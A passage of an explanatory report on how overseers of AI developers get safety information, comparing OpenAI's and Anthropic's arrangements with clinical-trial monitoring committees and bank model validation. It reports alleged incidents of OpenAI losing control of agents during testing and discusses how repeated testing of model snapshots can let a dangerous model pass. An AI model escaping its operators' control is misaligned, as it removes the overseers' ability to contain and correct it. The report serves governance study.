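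The overlap helps with access because nine of the nonprofit's directors already see whatever the company's board sees and don't depend on anyone to pass it on. A fully separate board would be more independent but might know less. Kolter's position shows this trade-off, since he has the clearest loyalties but relies the most on clause 10. The overlap doesn't give directors access to information that never reached the company's board.

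In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the restructuring agreement because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### After September 2026

OpenAI had committed to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and to publish its first annual report on progress towards its mission, by around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. In early September it had done neither. Vélez and Vince didn't count towards the first commitment because both had joined both boards. Outsiders can check these two commitments, but they can't check most of the committee's powers.

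Not For Private Gain called for the annual report to cover the committee's staff and funding, when it learned of each safety incident and how it responded. OpenAI could satisfy clause 17 without including any of this, because the clause requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission.

Several authorities have tried to get the records themselves. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September with 16 questions for Altman. Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on independent investigators, TechSpot reported. On 30 September Bonta served a subpoena. He already had regular meetings with OpenAI under the memorandum, but evidently the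 meetings had not given him what he needed.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers also allege that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has tested these claims yet, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident.

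OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including detailed technical and independent reports. Pusateri also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

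The committee's own count of incidents isn't public. If the company's board received a list of 27, clause 10 entitled Kolter to that list as well. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the nonprofit must defend itself over conduct that its own committee was supposed to oversee. The case may still produce some answers, because Bonta's lawyers can seek to question Kolter under oath about May, June and July. The public learned about the committee's two formal delays from his testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

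Bonta has also asked for stronger powers than the memorandum gave him. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) appears alongside a 24 September announcement in which 25 attorneys general, including Delaware's, urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. They wanted government investigators to have "direct access to books and records" after an incident and to publish their findings. Eleven months earlier, California and Delaware had accepted an agreement with OpenAI that gave neither state such access to the company's safety records.

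## Anthropic's risk reports and who may read them in full

Anthropic's overseers get most of their information under a policy that the company wrote for itself, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has rights under agreements with two states. That policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under the policy, Anthropic gives information to its board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The newest trustee, appointed in July, is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

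### Who writes, signs and reads a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the dangers its models pose, the protections against them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model.

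The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release. Under the policy, different readers get different versions of the assessment.

| Reader | What they receive | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The draft, internal feedback and any outside feedback available | Before approval | Approve the report and make the decisions that follow from it |
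| Board | The report, the executives' decisions and internal feedback | Promptly after approval | Usually no vote on the report |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same as the board, plus regular briefings | Promptly after approval | Request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers |
| Outside reviewers, if there is a review | The report, with only the cuts that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require | Within a week of the board | Publish a critique, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days |
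| At least 200 employees | The full final report | No set date | Object if the public version misleads |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal cuts | No set date | Raise concerns |
| The public | A version that discloses each cut | On publication | Read it |

Anthropic's directors therefore get the full assessment, not just a summary. This is more than OpenAI's agreement with California guarantees Kolter. But the report is still management's account of the evidence. The policy doesn't entitle directors to see the underlying test records or to question the specialists who wrote the report. It also doesn't include outside feedback in the list of documents that the executives must pass on to the board.

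The directors usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it, with one exception. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but still want to go ahead because its models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. A company racing its competitors will find the argument tempting, so it is sensible to require a vote here. However, the executives are presumably the first to judge whether the argument played a major role.

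Anthropic also doesn't publish a risk report with each new model. The report published on 14 August covered its models as of 15 July. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't set out the same steps for sending that analysis to the directors.

Even a full report can miss something important. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in this protection, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report. The gap was still open when the company issued its previous risk report in February. If the specialists who wrote that report didn't know about the gap, a director could have read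 every page without learning of it, because finding it required checking which filters were running.

### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy under their own names or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, so it can reach the board without going through the officer.

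The scaling policy makes no such provision for complaints about the chief executive. An executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer may well report to Amodei, so an employee with a complaint about Amodei would have reason to hesitate. Anthropic has a separate, more detailed policy on reporting breaches. The company says that in February 2026 it added more reporting channels to that policy and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

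Most complaints go to management first. Anthropic promises to investigate them promptly and to tell the board straight away if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. The board also gets a quarterly update that covers unsubstantiated complaints. Managers who want to suppress a complaint would probably start by finding it unsubstantiated, but a director who sees it in the update can ask why they dismissed it, though perhaps three months late. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

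### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In autumn 2026 it studied the August report's section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development too quickly for people to manage. That review was part of METR's larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

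A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

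Anthropic also showed METR the private version of the risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Much of the disagreement was about whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. Under the scaling policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less sure in private. In the unredacted report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two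 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence left out a doubt that Anthropic had recorded privately, though it wasn't false. The directors should have seen that doubt, since the policy entitles them to the underlying report, but they would still have needed help interpreting it. METR estimated from a combined index of many tests that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

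No director could tell from these numbers alone whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, the company must get an outside review of any risk report with significant cuts. Anthropic's own interpretation of an ambiguous number therefore partly determines whether outsiders must check its work.

METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could cut any non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It did so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, especially in a study of whether AI is advancing too fast, but the public has to take much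 of METR's reasoning on trust. Directors can avoid this by asking METR or Anthropic for the full version, though the scaling policy doesn't require anyone to send it to them.

METR had been more critical of the February report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, which doesn't imply that the risk was high. A part-time director who read the same section might easily have accepted its argument. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

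Anthropic and METR had tried this arrangement a year earlier, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude models might sabotage people's work. The report came out with two reviews, one by METR and an internal one by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and the internal reviewers' team all the text it had cut from the public version and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Other companies could easily publish their internal reviewers' names too, so that a director knows whom to call.

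### What outside reviewers add, and what they lack

Reviewers like METR have technical expertise that part-time directors usually lack. They also publish their verdict, so management has to answer it in public and a worried director can cite it.

But METR had no legal right to take part and no power to stop a release. Its review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the August report covered. By then, an objection could more easily influence the next decision than change one already made.

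Anthropic had meanwhile begun to give outside evaluators wider access inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Six METR employees received equipment and desks at Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic kept the authority to require some cuts to their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture will also supply evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Evaluators with this access could object before a release. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each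 expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. The scaling policy doesn't bar friends of Anthropic employees from being formal reviewers, though it does bar people who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, in a relationship with or living with an employee.

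METR's verdict on the February report suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic. The point about revocation is harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes including such evaluators in legislation on advanced AI. A legal requirement would answer much of Gyges's objection, depending on who could choose and remove the evaluators.

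### A policy that the company can rewrite

Anthropic has already changed more basic promises than these. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy, and the commitment no longer applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. The rewrite also introduced the risk reports, which gave overseers new material to read.

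Anthropic has since widened access in some ways and narrowed it in others. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and the right to regular briefings. When Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of it, and he thought the trust should at least request one next time. METR's review came from METR's own separate study.

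In July Anthropic narrowed staff access to its full risk reports. They had gone to everyone with regular clearance, but the required minimum is now 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are both reasonable concerns. Still, the change leaves fewer people who could notice if a public report is worded more confidently than the full one.

Amodei alone can't cut off the board's access, because the board has to approve changes to the policy. But the board only has to consult the trust, so the trust could lose its new powers even if it objects.

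### Google and Meta

METR has also seen some evidence from inside Google and Meta. Both companies took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on risks from the companies' internal use of AI. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval. None of the four companies in the pilot had a right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to hold them robustly to account.

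The pilot dealt with internal use, so it provides little evidence about who at Google or Meta approves a public release or whether their directors read more than a summary. It does show that an outside group can examine four competitors and publish a joint report without giving any of them a veto. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of this kind.

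## Clinical trials: committees that see the data before the sponsor does

Anthropic's directors and METR both see the company's test results after its executives do. In many large drug trials, by contrast, a small group of outside experts called the data monitoring committee sees the results before the sponsor, usually the drug company paying for the trial. The committee reviews them at intervals and advises the sponsor whether to continue. The sponsor doesn't find out whether its drug works until the trial ends.

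In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended formal committees of this kind. To protect patients, someone had to review the results as they came in, and the advisers doubted that the people running a trial could be fully objective about them. Government-funded trials adopted the committees first, and drug companies began to use them widely in the 1990s.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out how the committees should work in two advisory documents. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is the current guidance. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) will eventually replace it, but was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). FDA regulations require a committee only for emergency research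 on patients who can't give consent, though the agency strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm.

The international rules on good clinical practice (E6) also leave the choice to the sponsor, but expect any committee to have written procedures and keep minutes. The body that writes them has since adopted an annex on newer kinds of trial, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. Since 1998, NIH has had its own monitoring requirements for the trials it funds. In November 2026 it proposed extending them to all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is studies other than trials, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

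### Why the sponsor should not look

In a typical trial, patients are randomly assigned to get either the new drug or a placebo or older treatment. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting what. Comparing the two groups halfway through would give everyone a strong hint about whether the drug works, and people would act on it. A doctor who knew the drug seemed to be failing might stop enrolling the sickest patients, or watch the ones already enrolled more closely.

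A sponsor that hasn't seen the comparative results can also change a trial without suspicion. Trials can last for years, and sponsors often need to change them along the way, for instance because a rival drug has come out. Suppose a sponsor says it will stop recruiting patients over 75 because of a rival drug. If it has seen that its own drug does badly in that group, nobody can tell whether the rival drug was the real reason. The FDA calls the resulting bias "unavoidable, but unmeasurable".

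The FDA doesn't think a promise of silence is enough, because even one employee who knows the interim results might give them away by facial expression or body language without telling anyone. Although the FDA has wide legal powers, its own staff also generally choose to stay blind to these results until the trial is over, because they have to judge the sponsor's requests to change it. This is a reason not to assume that every overseer should see everything at once.

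### How the results reach the committee

An independent statistician holds the codes that link each patient to a treatment. Before each meeting, the statistician prepares an open report for the committee and the sponsor, and a closed report for the committee alone.

| Document | Contents | Readers during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Open report | Figures for all patients together, such as enrolment, dropouts and late data | The committee and the sponsor, who can pass on what doctors and ethics boards need |
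| Closed report | Benefits and harms for each treatment group | The committee and the statistician |
| Minutes of the closed session | The discussion of those figures and the reasons for the advice | The committee |
| Recommendation | Continue, change, pause or stop, with as few figures as possible | The sponsor, and regulators or ethics boards where appropriate |

The meeting follows the same division. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can explain why some data are late or bring news from other trials. They then leave, and the committee discusses the closed report with only the statistician in the room. Afterwards the committee may meet the sponsor to give its advice. The advice is usually a single sentence telling the sponsor to continue as planned, which reveals very little. If the committee wants a change, it explains why and discloses only the data the sponsor needs in order to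 decide.

Closed reports often label the treatments "Group A" and "Group B" in case somebody loses a copy, and the committee receives the key separately. The FDA thinks the committee should have the key, though some people have argued that withholding it would keep the committee neutral. The committee has to know which group took the new drug to weigh benefits against harms, and because it needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

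The statistician who designed the trial understands the data best, but also attends the meetings where the sponsor discusses changes. The FDA thinks that seeing the results would almost inevitably affect that person's opinions in those meetings, so it prefers a statistician from outside the company who takes no part in such decisions. It also concedes that the older practice of using the trial's own statistician has mostly worked well, and that an outside contractor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

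Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that committees often get data on a drug's benefits only if they ask. A committee that has seen only safety data usually asks because something in the data looks bad, so the sponsor can infer from the request that there is a problem. Cytel, which sells statistical services to drug companies, recommends including the benefit data by default. OpenAI's directors had a similar difficulty in 2022 and 2023, when asking for paperwork could sound like an accusation.

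After the trial, the FDA can ask for the minutes of the closed sessions and the data behind each interim analysis, so the secrecy is temporary. It advises sponsors to archive the data, but recommends that the committee, or the group preparing its confidential reports, keep the minutes. If a committee ignored a clear danger, these records would show what it had seen and when.

### Who appoints the members, and what they agree to

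The sponsor generally chooses the members, gives the committee its task and pays for its work. The FDA accepts that this makes committees "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". To limit the problem, it says members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Members also shouldn't treat patients in the trial. People with strong views on the drug are usually a poor choice too, because they may have what the FDA calls an intellectual conflict of interest.

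The FDA also advises sponsors to avoid anyone whose relationships with the company's employees could reasonably affect their objectivity. This test is broader than the one in Anthropic's scaling policy, which lets employees' friends serve as formal reviewers. Applying it strictly in a small field like AI safety would exclude some qualified reviewers. The FDA has the same concern about medicine, where the most knowledgeable researchers have usually worked with someone involved in the trial.

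A committee can have as few as three members. Most consist of doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, sometimes with an ethicist or a person who has the disease. Inker (2026) notes in *Data Safety Monitoring Boards and the Case for Publishing Negative Results* that experience is hard to get. There are few formal ways to learn the job, and sponsors often want people who have done it before. AI companies would face a worse shortage of experienced members, since hardly anyone has served on such a committee for an AI model.

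The members and the sponsor agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols and in any case before anyone analyses the interim results. It sets out:

- the questions the committee has to answer and the advice it can give
- when it meets, how many members must attend and who may be in the room
- who prepares each report, who can read it and where it is kept
- how the sponsor checks members for conflicts of interest
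- how members join or leave, and how the sponsor can disband the committee

The last item comes from the 2024 draft, which says the charter should also provide for telling the FDA about such changes and the reasons for them. This is a modest but clever protection, because a sponsor could still remove a difficult committee but would have to explain why to the agency that will later decide whether to approve the drug.

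Advarra argues that the charter should also settle how quickly the sponsor must respond to advice and what happens if the sponsor disagrees. The company sells the service of running such committees and has an interest in more elaborate charters. But Advarra is right that people will have trouble agreeing on the answers if they first discuss these questions during a crisis.

### Three looks at the data

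The charter or the trial's analysis plan also sets how strong the evidence must be before the committee recommends stopping early, because repeated looks at the same trial's data can mislead even an honest committee.

Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and they test the data once, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing three times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 11%.

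The O'Brien-Fleming method, published in 1979, keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. For three equally spaced looks, the p-value thresholds are about 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045. These are for a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction.

A hypothetical heart drug trial has two groups of equal size and is due to end after 300 deaths. The committee reviews the data after 100, 200 and 300 deaths. A simple test statistic, *z*, is the difference in the number of deaths between the two groups, divided by the square root of all deaths so far. A larger *z* makes chance a less plausible explanation for the difference.

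| Look | Deaths so far | Threshold | *z* needed | Smallest difference that is enough (placebo to drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.0005 | 3.47 | 68 to 32 |
| Second | 200 | 0.014 | 2.45 | 118 to 82 |
| Third | 300 | 0.045 | 2.00 | 168 to 132 |

In this simple case, the drug group needs to have 36 fewer deaths than the control group at every look. That difference is overwhelming after 100 deaths and only moderately convincing after 300, but by then there is no need to hurry.

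Suppose the first look shows 60 deaths on placebo and 40 on the drug. Then *z* is 20 divided by 10, or 2, and the probability is about 0.046. The drug works by the usual 5% standard, and a sponsor who saw this would have strong reason to stop and announce a success. But the result falls far short of what the agreed rule requires for stopping, so the trial goes on. If it ends with 165 deaths on placebo and 135 on the drug, *z* is about 1.7 and the drug has failed to show a benefit.

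Statisticians also use rules that make it easier to stop early than the thresholds of 0.0005 and 0.014 do. The advantage comes from choosing a rule before anybody knows which one will help the drug. If a sponsor could choose after seeing 60 deaths against 40, it could easily find respectable arguments for a looser threshold. If it signed the plan two years earlier, it can only argue about whether the result met the threshold.

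A committee doesn't decide by the thresholds alone. It may let a trial continue after the drug has crossed the threshold for benefit, perhaps because a worrying side effect has appeared. It can also recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence. But if it stops a trial early for benefit when the drug hasn't crossed the threshold, the 5% guarantee no longer holds and the result becomes hard to interpret.

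### AstraZeneca's 79%

In March 2021 a monitoring board, as these committees are also known, caught AstraZeneca presenting the results of its Covid-19 vaccine trial too favourably. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease among more than 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February.

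The board had already seen more recent cases. It wrote on the same day to the company and to the US government agencies backing the trial. According to The Washington Post, which obtained the letter, the board said that later data showed an efficacy of between 69% and 74%. It objected that the company had published the most favourable data instead of the most recent and complete.

Shortly after midnight, one of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the board's concern public and urged AstraZeneca to release up-to-date figures. AstraZeneca answered that its numbers came from an interim analysis planned in advance, and promised fuller results within 48 hours. On 25 March it reported 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases. The trial results published in the New England Journal of Medicine that September showed 74% efficacy.

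AstraZeneca's 79% figure was correct for the cases up to 17 February, and it lay within the margin of error of the revised result (68% to 82%). The problem was that a reader would naturally assume the company was reporting the latest evidence it had. Reporting test scores from an earlier version of an AI model creates the same problem.

The board could object within hours because it already held the newer data and only had to compare them with a press release. Helen Toner, by contrast, had to find the documents behind the GPT-4 approvals.

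It also helped that the board could report to someone outside AstraZeneca. NIAID had organised it to monitor several government-backed vaccine trials, so it didn't depend on the company for its appointment. A company-appointed committee normally reports only to the company and owes it confidentiality. If such a committee had written an equally angry letter, the public might never have heard of it.

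Many people were already nervous about this vaccine after reports of rare blood clots in Europe, and the public dispute over a few percentage points may have done more harm by worrying them than the original figure did by misleading them. A private phone call before the announcement would have been better for everyone. If AstraZeneca had been required to show the board its press release a day in advance, the board could have asked for the newer figures then.

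The monitoring board caught the 79% figure because AstraZeneca published it. If an executive had instead given it to the company's directors in a private briefing, the monitoring board would have had no way of knowing. A committee meant to protect directors from misleading summaries therefore needs to see those summaries as well as the data.

### What the committees can't do

In almost all cases a committee can only advise, and the sponsor decides. The FDA will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. A sponsor that continues a trial against the committee's advice takes a considerable risk, because the FDA can later read the minutes and may have to decide whether to approve the drug. But patients could be harmed in the meantime. The FDA does ask sponsors to report all recommendations about a drug's safety, including minor ones such as lowering the dose. The law also requires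 sponsors to report some of the underlying findings quickly.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, has more formal power than a data monitoring committee but a weaker right to information. It isn't obvious which committee is in the stronger position.

The committee's dependence on the sponsor for appointments and fees is harder to measure. A member who hopes to serve again might hesitate to recommend stopping a valuable trial. But sponsors have a strong interest in a credible committee, because doctors and regulators will distrust results supervised by a compliant one. AI developers have less incentive to set up credible oversight, because in most cases nobody has to approve their product based on its test results.

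A committee also sees only what the trial has collected. If doctors don't record a symptom, or if a side effect appears five years after the last visit, the closed report won't include it. Late data cause a milder form of the same problem. The FDA warns that a committee with out-of-date figures can't make sure a trial is still safe. The sponsor reviews reports of individual side effects, while the committee normally looks mainly at totals for each group, with details of the most serious cases. An AI overseer would have to be similarly selective, perhaps by reading a sample of approval records.

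### What carries over to AI releases

An AI developer can't stay blind to its test results as a drug sponsor can. A drug normally stays the same during a trial, but a developer tests its model throughout development and may change it as soon as the next day to correct a fault. Hiding dangerous results from the engineers would also be reckless, since they are the ones who can switch the model off.

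Drug developers are in much the same position in small early trials, which often have no comparison group. The sponsor and the doctors know the results as they arrive, and the FDA considers secrecy less relevant. It doesn't usually recommend a committee for these trials, but it suggests considering one if the risk looks unusually high, or if the person running the trial also makes the product and so has strong financial or intellectual incentives. Both conditions apply to a company testing its own frontier model.

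The most useful feature of drug trials to copy is probably the route the results take. The testers would send the complete results to a committee and to management at the same time, in a format the committee had agreed to beforehand. Executives could attend an open session to explain the product and its deadlines, then leave while the committee questioned the testers. The company would still employ the testers, as banks employ their model validators.

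AI developers could also fix their analysis in advance, as clinical researchers do. OpenAI already does part of this by setting warning levels for its automated tests. But a threshold isn't enough without an agreed method. METR's estimates of the pace of AI progress fell on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, depending on how METR calculated them. In a plan written beforehand, Anthropic would have specified which method to use and what to do if the margin of error included the threshold. People could still have criticised the choice of method, but nobody could have suspected Anthropic of making it after seeing the results.

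Repeated looks are a danger in AI testing as well. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but a noisy test has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. If the company tests five equally dangerous snapshots of the model, and luck affects each test separately, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real snapshots resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. But a committee that sees only the snapshot that passed can't correct for the other four. It needs a list of every test run, including the failures, and a rule set in advance about which snapshot counts.

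Drug trials are less helpful for deciding what to measure. A heart trial can count deaths, which doctors and patients care about directly. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon measures the real danger only indirectly, and experts may disagree about how well. If the test is poor, a precise threshold would limit argument without making anyone safer.

Timing is another difficulty, because many trials run for years, while OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout. A committee that meets twice a year would have missed the whole episode. For short trials, the FDA suggests pausing enrolment so that the committee can review the first patients' results before the next group enrols. An AI company could similarly release a model to a small share of users and wait for the committee's advice before releasing it more widely.

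Some blinding may still be possible. An outside group could write a set of safety tests, keep the questions secret and run them only on the version the company intends to release. The results would go first to the committee, which would immediately tell the company about any sign of serious danger. The engineers couldn't have adjusted the model to questions they had never seen. After one use, however, the group would need to write at least some new questions, because a company that learns which tests its model failed can train the next version to pass them.

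## Banks: independent model validation and the London Whale

Banks mostly rely on their own employees to check the mathematical models they use to approve loans, value investments and estimate possible losses, whereas drug companies bring in outside committees to oversee their trials. Most people who test AI models also work for the company that built them, so AI developers could copy the banks' methods more easily than the drug companies'.

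In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model validation that bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also regulates banks, adopted it in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it in April 2026. Less than a year after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase hurriedly approved a faulty model that was supposed to measure the risk of certain trades. It lost at least $6.2 billion on those trades in 2012.

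### What regulators expected from 2011

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the 2011 text with small changes, defines a model as a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. A model can cause losses if it contains errors or if people use it for something it wasn't built to do.

The regulators' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives if they didn't build the model and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They also need enough technical knowledge to find the faults, and enough authority and support from senior management to make others fix them. The regulators suggested judging influence by looking for cases in which a review had changed a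 model or its use. A director could apply the same test to an AI company's safety panel.

The regulators also warned that the people who use a model make lopsided critics, because they seldom question a result that favours them.

A bank should validate a model as thoroughly as the risk requires before first using it. If the validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight limits, until they are fixed. Staff who control risk should have the authority to restrict a model. They can grant temporary exceptions to the validation procedure, which should come with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation. When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes.

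Banks should also keep an inventory of all their models, including those still in development and those recently retired. Each entry should generally include:

- the model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions
- its inputs, where they come from, and its outputs
- whether it works properly and when staff last updated it
- any exceptions to the bank's policy
- the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it
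- the dates of completed and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid

A model variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry in the inventory. Under this rule, Anthropic would list Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately even though they share an underlying model. In 2022, a similar inventory at OpenAI could have listed the three GPT-4 enhancements separately, with a validation date for only one.

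### Auditors who read the records

Under the 2011 guidance, senior managers report regularly to the board on significant model risks and on whether staff are following the bank's policies. Directors who had only these reports would depend on management's account, as OpenAI's directors did.

The bank's internal auditors check that account. They examine the records of how staff used and validated each model, including whether the validations happened on time. They also test whether the model inventory is accurate and complete, and whether the validators have the skill, objectivity and standing to report problems. The auditors report their findings to the board or its delegate.

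The regulators still expected validation reports to include clear executive summaries covering a model's purpose, results, main limitations and key assumptions. Directors could keep reading summaries because someone outside the modelling team had also read the records.

However, the auditors are employees too, and they need to understand the models well enough to know when a record looks wrong. The guidance also doesn't provide for directors to read the validation records or question the validators directly, so the board will probably miss anything the auditors miss.

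### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the fullest account of JPMorgan's losses. The investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents and interviewed bank staff and regulators. Four former London employees central to the events refused to talk to them, so evidence of the traders' intentions comes mainly from emails, recorded calls and notes of the bank's own interviews.

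JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not otherwise used. Its London traders bought and sold credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The net face value of these contracts grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The trades were so large that they moved the market, and the press called the unknown trader behind them the London Whale.

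JPMorgan had limits on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. The limits were $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. To calculate VaR, the bank worked out how its current holdings would have performed on each of the previous 264 trading days, then averaged the 33 worst results. It expected to lose more than this on about five days in every hundred.

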